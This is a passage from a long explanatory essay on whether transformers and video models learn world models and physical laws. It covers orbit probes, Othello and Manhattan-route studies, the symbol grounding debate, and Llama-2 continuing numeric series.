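In a circular orbit with a radius of 1 and GM = 1, the planet moves through one radian per time unit, or 0.2 radians per step. If it is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.98007, −0.19867) one step ago and will be at (0.98007, 0.19867) one step later. The vertical parts cancel, and the horizontal part is 0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007 = −0.03987. Dividing by 0.04, the square of the time step, gives −0.9967. The true acceleration is −1, directed at the star, so the estimate is off by about a third of a per cent.

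The estimate is a weighted sum of three positions: the network's two inputs and the output it has to produce. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so if it can read all three positions at the same layer, it can recover the force on a circular orbit almost exactly, however the network arrives at its prediction. Even a lookup table from pairs of positions to next positions would pass this test if a probe could read its inputs and output together.

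The argument is weaker for elongated orbits, which supports Liu and colleagues' case. On an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1 and an eccentricity of 0.4, the estimated acceleration at the closest approach is about 3 per cent too small. With a semi-major axis of 0.5 and an eccentricity of 0.8, the planet comes within 0.1 of the star, where the true acceleration is 100 but the estimate is only about 19, because the planet swings around the star within a couple of steps.

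Orbits like this are extreme for this dataset, but their strong forces have a large effect on R². If the probe's test data included such close passes, the weighted sum could hardly have reached an R² of 0.999, and the network must have encoded something closer to the inverse-square force. Scoring the probe separately on close passes and near-circular orbits would show how much of the result the weighted sum explains.

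A high probe score could also have little to do with training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a transformer that extracts digits of numbers written in different bases. Some of the quantities a probe could read from it were already highly readable before training. For orbits, the 100-point network partly checks for this, since it also receives the planet's position but scores only about 0.9 for force.

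The usual next step is to edit the force inside the network and see whether the prediction changes, but the result would be hard to interpret here. Liao and Cao consider tests of this kind confounded when the edited quantity is linear in the network's output, because editing it shifts the output for purely algebraic reasons. The force in the two-point network nearly fits this description because, for given inputs, it is almost a linear function of the next position.

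A probe also checks one moment at a time, so it can miss errors in how a model moves from one moment to the next. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They added noise to a correct simulator's transitions and used the noisy simulator to plan the cart's movements. Probes still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but the controller performed worse. Besides probing, they recommend comparing a model's predictions several steps ahead with its encoding of the real outcome.

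### Two criteria and two later replications

Vafa's team asked whether a network can learn forces from a few examples and extrapolate correctly. Liu and colleagues asked whether a linear probe can find the force in an unchanged network. They did not repeat Vafa's adaptation test, so their results don't establish that the two-point network would pass it. The two papers differ in both training and criterion, which makes it hard to say how much each difference contributed to their different conclusions.

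Internò and colleagues changed only the criterion. They trained a transformer of the original size on 10 million two-body systems, without Liu and colleagues' changes, and tested it on orbits outside the training range. A linear probe on the unchanged network predicted forces that correlated at 0.91 with the true ones. The same kind of probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for a good part of the correlation. After full fine-tuning on forces, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, which means the fine-tuned network roughly reversed the direction of the force.

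They trace the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of the Sun. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the parts of the network that changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. This supports the objection that the adaptation test partly destroys what it is supposed to measure.

This doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law, though. The probe's average error was still about 25 per cent, and for Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions found a 1/r² term, but it also found a term depending on distance and mass that isn't in Newton's law.

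Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the network predicts how the planet moves relative to its star and also learns to predict how its own activations change as the planet moves. The team then fine-tuned each version on 25 force labels per orbit, for eight planets at two time intervals, and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. A cosine of 1 means the direction is right, and 0 means it is off by a right angle. The average was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for the modified one, which suggests that changes in training can improve adaptation even with bins and a long context. However, the comparison used only one training run per version, and the modified network's predictions are still far from Newton's law.

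The same experiments suggest that a network's ability to encode forces is separate from its ability to predict orbits. When the team trained the plain network to also output the planet's angular momentum, its average squared error on future positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². When they trained it to output force instead, the error rose to 4.88 AU², though it varied enormously between the three training runs.

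Christou and colleagues also fitted linear readouts for acceleration to four of their networks without fine-tuning them. The normalised error was about 0.99 for all four, on a scale where always answering zero would score 1. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found. Christou's networks trained on 100,000 systems rather than 10 million, and the readouts predicted acceleration rather than force, so either difference might be responsible. Running both probes on the same network would be a simple way to find out.

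## Board games and street maps with exact rules

The orbit results are hard to interpret partly because the same orbit has several good descriptions. A board game has a more obvious description, a list of what is on each square. According to Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), two studies of the game Othello are perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form world models.

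### Finding the board inside a move predictor

In Othello, each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so a move can alter squares far from the one where the disc was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one per playable square, and the network was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. That network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

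The team then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong, while probes made from small neural networks got 1.7 per cent wrong. Mitchell was unimpressed at first, because a probe that powerful might itself work out the board from the list of moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, answered this objection by relabelling each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove this result and failed.

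Both teams also edited the network's internal board, for example by flipping one disc, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, about 2.7 moves per position were wrong or missing. Nanda and colleagues reduced this to 0.10 by adding a single vector at each layer. Li and colleagues used a more complicated edit and got 0.12, or 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The network therefore uses the board that the probes find. No one has shown the same for force in the orbit transformers.

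Yuan and Søgaard's later replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), is less conclusive than it sounds. They trained seven language-model designs, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, on Othello games. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the error rate was 3 to 6 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining on ordinary language often slowed learning. After 200,000 games, for example, T5's error rate was 33 per cent with language pretraining and 16 per cent without it.

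Yuan and Søgaard also found that they could map one model's activations closely onto another's, which they consider much stronger evidence than the earlier probes. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, 27 to 38 per cent of those models' moves were illegal, so the models did not share an accurate representation of the board.

### Directions through Manhattan

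The share of legal moves can be a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are so rarely full.

The team's main example was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, using only shortest routes for some models and random walks for others. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

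The team then forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. When detours replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. For the random-walk network, 97 per cent of routes were still valid when random detours replaced half of its turns.

The random-walk network did worse on a test of whether it accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. It scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect. A street map reconstructed from its routes contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

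Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They also replaced the encoded position with a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network then output the turn that was correct from the new position, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted random intersections.

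They attribute the failures to crowding. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations, so the signal for the true position can be weaker than the signal for another intersection. This happens especially late in long rides that are still far from the destination, a situation that is very rare in the training data. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the success rate on detours from 63 to 72 per cent and the continuation score from 0.52 to 0.69. Crowding therefore explains only some of the failures.

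The two studies disagree less about the networks trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections. The same kind of transformer can learn a good map or a poor one, depending on the routes it is trained on. Similarly, in Vafa's 2024 tests on Othello, the network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as the team introduced unexpected moves.

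### The inductive bias probe on a line and on Othello

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to two domains with exact rules. They again scored how well networks make similar predictions for inputs that share a state (R-IB) and distinguish inputs with different states (D-IB).

The simpler domain, the lattice, is a line of up to five positions. A walker starts at one end, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place. All the networks learned to predict legal moves 100 per cent of the time on the five-position line.

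In randomly chosen Othello games, two sequences that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore score well by checking which squares the players had used. To prevent this, the team used 210 openings that were all reorderings of the same ten moves.

They tested transformers and four other architectures that process a sequence by updating a running summary. The "untrained" networks in the table start from random weights and are trained only on the probe's small datasets.

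| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

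The transformer had the lowest scores on the lattice, even though the lattice has only five positions to track. On Othello, pretraining on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so by this measure it was slightly worse at generalising from the board than a network with no pretraining.

### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that have the same legal next moves. Training a network to predict the next move does less to make it distinguish two boards if the same moves are legal on both.

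For example, suppose the only discs on the board are on squares F, G and H of one row, with H at the edge. It is Black's turn:

| | E | F | G | H | Black's legal moves | White's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | empty | white | black | white | E | D |
| Board 2 | empty | white | black | black | E | none |

On both boards, Black can only play E, which traps the white disc on F. White can then play D and capture three discs if H is white, but has no move if H is black.

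Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, and in one case the predicted board had several wrong squares but exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They also calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46 on Othello, and for pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. The network was therefore more likely to give the same answer for two boards if they allowed the same moves. All five architectures showed this gap in both domains.

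The gap might have another cause, since boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in general. On the lattice with five positions, the middle three allow the same moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A network that only confused nearby positions would therefore also produce a gap.

However, other evidence supports the idea that legal moves matter. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the Othello network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. At that stage of the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough to identify the legal moves.

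The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it still distinguishes nearly all of them. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping helps, because if the network confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next turn is still legal. A network can therefore tend to group states by their legal moves and still have an accurate map.

### Better answers about new questions

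Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks to answer three questions about the board: which colour has more discs ("majority tiles"), whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Pretraining helped a lot here, raising the transformer's accuracy from 0.754 to 0.956 on majority tiles, from 0.855 to 0.965 on the two halves, and from 0.967 to 0.996 on the edge.

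This is hard to reconcile with the transformer's inductive bias scores, which pretraining had worsened. The tasks may explain the difference. Because the probe's labels are random, a learner has to recognise the whole board to extrapolate correctly. Judging which colour has more discs requires less accuracy, since a few wrong squares usually don't change the answer.

Vafa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without plus or minus signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate.

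The untrained RNN has a large influence on this result. Its R-IB of 0.23 and D-IB of 0.99 are close to those of a learner that answers by coin toss, but its ratio is about 23, five times the next highest. The correlations are still negative without it, so the experiment does not support using this ratio to predict how well a network will learn new questions about the board.

### Rules of thumb and algorithms

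In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme created by Nanda examined how the Othello network computes the board state. As Mitchell recounts, they found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One was roughly "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours". The rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board. The students conjectured that the network has a "bag of heuristics" rather than a short algorithm.

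Mitchell compares the network's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles, rather than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. One reason is that the rules couldn't easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. That would be a hard test for any network of this kind, however good its model of the game, because its 60 tokens don't include the extra squares.

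The best reply is that a transformer has to work this way. The obvious algorithm updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, and Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't do this with only eight layers. It has to work out many squares at once from partial information, and any method for doing so will look like a collection of local checks when someone examines it neuron by neuron. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would look similar if we could see only the processor's individual operations. Finding local rules therefore doesn't rule out a compact description of how they fit together, although nobody has yet found one for this network.

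The editing experiments are also evidence that heuristics don't explain the whole computation. The rule about A4 helps compute the board from the moves. The edits test the next step, which computes legal moves from the board, and that step worked even on boards that can't occur in a game. Rules that only reflected common positions should have failed on those boards.

Chess provides some evidence that transformers can do more than apply rules of thumb. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine built on a transformer. They found that Leela represents the best future moves internally and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. But Leela receives the board as input and learned to play well, so it never had to reconstruct a board from a list of moves.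 The result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but not that it would learn to do so by predicting the next token.

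## Training on physical data alone and the grounding objection

The Othello network learned to represent the board from the names of moves alone. Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a language model could do the same for the world at large, because they think a system that receives only symbols can't learn what the symbols stand for. This grounding objection is about meaning, but it also suggests why a language model might not learn physical laws, since it is trained only on descriptions of physical events, such as a stone falling. Researchers can test that explanation with networks trained only on physical data.

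### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every unknown word leads to more unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, because nothing would connect the words to things.

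Harnad was criticising the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He proposed connecting basic words to the senses through two kinds of internal representation. An *iconic* representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, and lets a system judge how alike two horses look. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, which lets the system name what it sees. Once enough words are connected to the senses in this way, other words can be defined using them. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features.

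Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the grounding objection to language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to achieve with it. A speaker who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open a window. A model trained only to predict text receives the forms but not the intentions, so it has no data on how the two are related. More text wouldn't help, since it would only add more forms.

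Bender and Koller's main example is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and replies in that speaker's place. It manages small talk. But when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send a reply that worked before, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

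The example combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In 2019, Bender and Koller described the bear attack to the language model GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction soon looked weaker. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often give plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult.

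Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, so chatbots don't strictly refute the prediction. Most chatbots also train on human ratings of their answers, and many train on images. Bender and Koller also concede that a collection of computer programs may include tests that list inputs and expected outputs, which would give a model partial access to what the programs do, though the model would need a built-in ability to recognise these tests. Still, this concession makes the argument hard to apply to ordinary text, which contains many similar pairs, such as physics exercises with their measured answers.

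### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. For the word "dog", they are:

| Kind of grounding | What the word's representation connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | An understanding shared by two speakers |
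| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four connect one representation to another. The same objection applies to Harnad's own remedy, which is to connect symbols to sensory representations. A stored image of a horse is another internal state, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a horse.

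To show that rich sensory data isn't enough for grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds. Like a language model, it only continues sequences that other people's lives produced. The recordings contain more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference of degree.

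"The Vector Grounding Problem" proposes two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because that information was useful. Training on text can meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but they can refer to it because they have heard or read about it. Fine-tuning on human ratings can meet the second condition when it rewards true answers, because the truth of an answer depends on the world.

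In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their most plausible case is a network that predicts moves in a board game. Training favours internal states that track the board because those states improve the network's predictions.

Harnad's reply, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), on the blog Skywritings, accepts that people learn most words through other words but argues that this indirect grounding has to start somewhere. Harnad estimates that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, provided the learner can recognise and handle the things those words refer to. People who have never seen uranium have handled other metals, while a language model has no words grounded in direct experience to start from. Harnad thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things would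 have a chance of grounding its words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is what matters but considers the problem unsolved.

The two sides disagree about whether a connection to the world entirely through other people counts as grounding. Experiments are unlikely to settle this, since both sides could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about what its words refer to. Experiments can more easily test whether contact with the world helps a network learn physical laws.

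### Orbits without words

None of these arguments implies that a system in contact with the world would learn physical laws. If a lack of physical data were the only thing keeping language models from learning laws, a network trained only on physical trajectories should learn them. In the orbit experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer only on planetary positions, and it still couldn't predict forces from a few examples. A network can therefore fail in this way without being trained on language. The cause might be next-token prediction itself or the details of the training.

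Someone who shares Harnad's view could reply that the orbit transformer also had only symbols defined by other symbols. It received positions as numbered bins, which were arbitrary symbols to the network when training began.

Plain numbers are closer than symbols to Harnad's iconic representations, because nearby positions have similar numbers. Liu and colleagues trained networks on plain numbers, but the networks encoded the force better than the ellipse only when they had a short history. So replacing symbols with quantities was not enough, and shortening the history is unrelated to contact with the world.

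It could also matter that the positions came from a simulator, so the network had no connection to real planets. This is a serious problem for a claim about reference but a much smaller one for a claim about laws, since simulated orbits follow Newton's law more exactly than any measurements do. Lemos and colleagues' graph network did recover gravity from real trajectories, but with two of Newton's laws built in.

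A third difference is that the orbit transformer never acts on anything. Acting can reveal quantities that watching can't, such as the mass of a planet that is tiny next to its star. Someone who could push the planet could easily work out its mass from the change in its speed. For example, a force of 10 newtons applied for one second changes the speed of a 1-kilogram ball by 10 metres per second, but that of a 10-kilogram ball by only 1 metre per second.

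The experiment therefore shows little about learners that can act. But the transformer's inability to act can't fully explain its failure, because it also failed on forces that Vafa and colleagues had scaled to remove the masses. Newton couldn't push planets either, though he had presumably thrown stones and so had some experience of acting on objects.

The orbit result is evidence that physical data isn't sufficient for learning a law. It can't refute Bender and Koller's claim that a link to something outside language is necessary for learning meaning, because the model that failed was trained without language. The Othello network is more relevant to their claim, because it was trained only on form. They could reply that the network still couldn't pick out a real Othello board from a row of objects, which is the kind of ability they say the octopus lacks.

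Whether a network learns how a domain works, though, depends at most partly on whether its data are words or measurements. One network learned the state of a game from symbols alone, while another trained only on physical data failed to learn a law.

### Videos and the nearest training case

Video is a richer test than coordinates because pixels preserve the layout of a scene, much as an iconic representation would. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated clips of simple two-dimensional shapes that moved and collided according to classical mechanics. Simulation let the team make as many clips as it needed and know the correct continuation of each one.

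The generators did perfectly on new clips from the same range as the training data but failed outside that range. Kang and colleagues found that in unfamiliar cases the generators copied the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. For instance, a generator trained only on red balls and blue squares would tend to continue a clip of a blue ball as if the ball were a blue square.

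This order of priorities is better evidence against a learned law than large errors would be. A network with a slightly wrong law of motion would also make mistakes at unfamiliar speeds, but it would make the same mistakes for red and blue balls, since colour doesn't affect how a ball moves. The network relies on colour much as the skin-lesion classifier relied on rulers.

Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video generators to discover fundamental physical laws. The clips they trained on were much less varied than the internet video used to train commercial generators, so the result might not apply to those generators. But other video generators do make mistakes with physics. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that objects in generated videos fall as if gravity were weaker than on Earth.

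A fall that looks slow in a video may be correct, because the video's scale is unknown. A fall of 0.64 seconds is correct for a ball dropped from two metres but too slow for one dropped from one metre. Comparing two falls within the same video is a better test, since the ratio of their times depends only on the ratio of their heights.

### What probes find inside video generators

A video generator might contain more physical information than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in three diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Such a model normally has no internal record of a real video, so the team created one by running the process backwards, turning real videos into noise in 100 steps and recording the network's activations along the way.

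They then trained linear probes to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, using two collections of videos made for this purpose. In one, the impossible videos show objects that vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Averaged over both collections, the probes reached 81.27 per cent for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71.36 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video.

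Probes on the compressed video that each diffusion model takes as input did no better than guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the network constructs the physical signal itself. The input must already contain the information in some form, since the network has no other source for it, but the network converts it into a form that a linear probe can read. Running the diffusion process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100 still reconstructed the video faithfully, but probe accuracy on WAN fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

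This is good evidence that the network distinguishes ordinary scenes from strange ones. It is weaker evidence that the network has learned physical laws, because a network could detect that an object has vanished without representing how fast objects fall. The team also used Kang and colleagues' simulated clips of a ball thrown through the air. Probes recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three models, and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two. But both quantities can be worked out from the first few frames, so these scores show that the networks track the ball but don't establish that they contain a rule for its fall.

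To find out which layers affect the physics of the generated videos, Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time and used their probes to judge whether the new videos looked less plausible. In WAN, noise in the early layers reduced plausibility the most, although the probes worked best on a much later layer. Noise disrupts everything a layer carries, so this experiment can't show that the network uses the particular signal the probes found. The Othello experiments were more specific, because researchers flipped a single disc and checked whether the right moves changed. Esmati and colleagues caution that their probes don't imply that the model explicitly represents physical laws.

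The ten-point lead over V-JEPA 2 also depends on the method. The team averaged accuracy over all layers, which lowers the score of any network that concentrates the information in a few of them. The type of probe can matter even more. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the original V-JEPA scored 47.5 on one task with a linear probe applied to a summary of the whole clip, and 95.0 with a probe that could compare different moments. A linear probe can therefore miss much of what a video model encodes about change over time.

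More powerful probes haven't found much information about force, however. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) compares several image and video models, and V-JEPA does best. Forces predicted from V-JEPA have a correlation of 0.37 with the true forces when the probe is linear, and 0.44 when the probe has about 4.3 million adjustable weights. For contact, R² rises from −0.14 with the linear probe to 0.07 with the larger one, which is barely better than always answering with the average. As with the planets, part of the difficulty may be that the recording doesn't determine the answer, since two people can hold the same box in the same position while squeezing it with different strengths.

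### The case for learning from the senses

Despite these results, some prominent researchers think training on sensory data will succeed where training on text falls short. Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, and Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, both argue this in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

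Li writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how objects respond to force. This is more an aim than a finding. Kang and colleagues' generators also learned statistical structure from moving objects, but they performed well only within the range of their training data. Li still needs to argue that more varied data or a different kind of training would produce a model that performs well outside that range.

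LeCun has more direct evidence. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, that borrowed a method from infant psychology. Infants tend to look longer at impossible events, and a model that has learned how objects behave should make larger prediction errors on them. The study found this effect in models that predict the hidden parts of a video in a learned, more abstract representation, while models that predict pixels stayed closer to chance.

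This test uses the model's own prediction errors, so it avoids a weakness of probes, which need a separate readout trained on labelled examples. Its results support LeCun's long-standing view that predicting every pixel is the wrong objective. Esmati and colleagues' results complicate that view, because their diffusion models learned by removing noise and still encoded the difference between possible and impossible events. The objective may affect how a network uses this information more than whether the network encodes it. Both studies tested only whether networks distinguish possible events from impossible ones, so neither establishes that a network has learned a law of motion.

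ABC News reports that LeCun also defines a world model more narrowly than Li does, requiring that it let an agent predict the results of its actions. By that definition, a network trained only on observations of orbits or on videos isn't a fair test. The robot models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in their later post, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are better candidates because they train on images, language, and the robot's movements and actions. This training favours internal states that help the robot act successfully, so it satisfies Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition for grounding more directly than human ratings do.

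A simulation with a known law could show whether acting also helps a network learn laws. Researchers could train two networks on the same scene of balls with hidden masses, letting one choose which balls to push and showing the other only balls that move without being pushed. They could then test how well both networks predict how far a given push would move balls heavier than any in training. To separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of better data, a third network could be trained on recordings of the first network's pushes. If the third network did as well as the first, the benefit would come from seeing the effects of pushes, which video can also show.

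## Language models that continue a series of numbers

The orbit, Othello and video networks were all trained on the kind of data that researchers later tested them on. Researchers can give a similar test to a language model trained on text, without training it further. They simulate a physical system, write its trajectory as text, and have the model continue the series of numbers. The model has to infer the pattern from the prompt alone.

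### From a trajectory to digits and back

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on Meta's Llama-2 in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*. They are not the Stanford group that retrained the orbit transformer. They rescaled each series to run from 1.50 to 8.50 so that every value had three digits, dropped the decimal points, and separated the values with commas. For example, if 0 becomes 150 and 1 becomes 850, the series 0.300, 0.819, 0.578 becomes "360,723,555". Each prompt contained about a thousand values and no instructions.

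Llama-2 reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. After the last comma, its probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 form a histogram with ten wide bins. Adding a "7" to the prompt gives the probabilities for the second digit of values that begin with 7, which splits that bin into ten narrower ones. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9, then "2" a probability of 0.5 and "3" a probability of 0.2, it gives the value 723 a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. The full three-digit distribution requires a hundred prompts, one for each pair of leading digits. The team reduced the computation by processing the text these prompts share only once, and by splitting only the most likely bins when it needed the finest detail.

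The result is a probability distribution for the next value, which the team could compare with the true one. For systems with some randomness, they measured the difference with the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

Here p is the true distribution and q is the model's. The distance is zero if the two are identical and grows as they overlap less.

### Llama-2 and the logistic map

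A Markov chain is a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The team generated chains with four states and random transition probabilities. As the context grew, Llama-2's predictions came close to the true probabilities. Even the version with 70 billion weights could handle at most about nine states. Memorisation is a very unlikely explanation, since there are 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible series of a thousand three-digit numbers, far more than any training data could contain.

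The team also used the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

next x = r x (1 − x)

With r = 3.9, the map is chaotic, so two series that start at almost the same value soon become very different. From x = 0.3, the next value is 3.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.819.

The noisy version adds a small random number to x before each step. How much this changes the next value depends on the slope of the map, 3.9 × (1 − 2x). At x = 0.3 the slope is 1.56, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives the next value a standard deviation of about 0.0156 around 0.819. One step later, at x = 0.819, the slope is −2.49 and the standard deviation is about 0.025. Near x = 0.5 the slope is almost zero, so the noise has almost no effect. A good forecaster has to predict both the next value and how uncertain it is.

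After 979 values, Llama-2's distribution for the 980th was close to the true one, and its predicted spread rose and fell with the slope. The team compared spreads at a temperature of 0.7, which narrows all of the model's distributions, because that setting gave the best match. The overall width of the distributions therefore partly reflects this choice, but a single setting can't explain why the spread depended on x in the right way.

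In most of the systems, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of values in the prompt. Liu, Boullé and colleagues call this an in-context scaling law, by analogy with the laws that relate a model's error to its size and training data. The exceptions were two kinds of random drift, where predictions stopped improving after about a hundred values. The team suggests this is because a drifting series keeps moving into new ranges, which could lead the model to ignore older values.

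The paper's title says that language models learn "governing principles", but the Markov chains had none to learn because their transition probabilities were random. The best a forecaster can do is count what followed each state. When the team wrote a program that does this, its error fell in much the same way as Llama-2's. For the logistic map, which does have a short formula, the team compared Llama-2 with a small neural network trained from scratch on the same series. With long contexts Llama-2 was more accurate, even though the network had the advantage of a built-in assumption that the noise follows a bell curve.

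### Rows of numbers that change together

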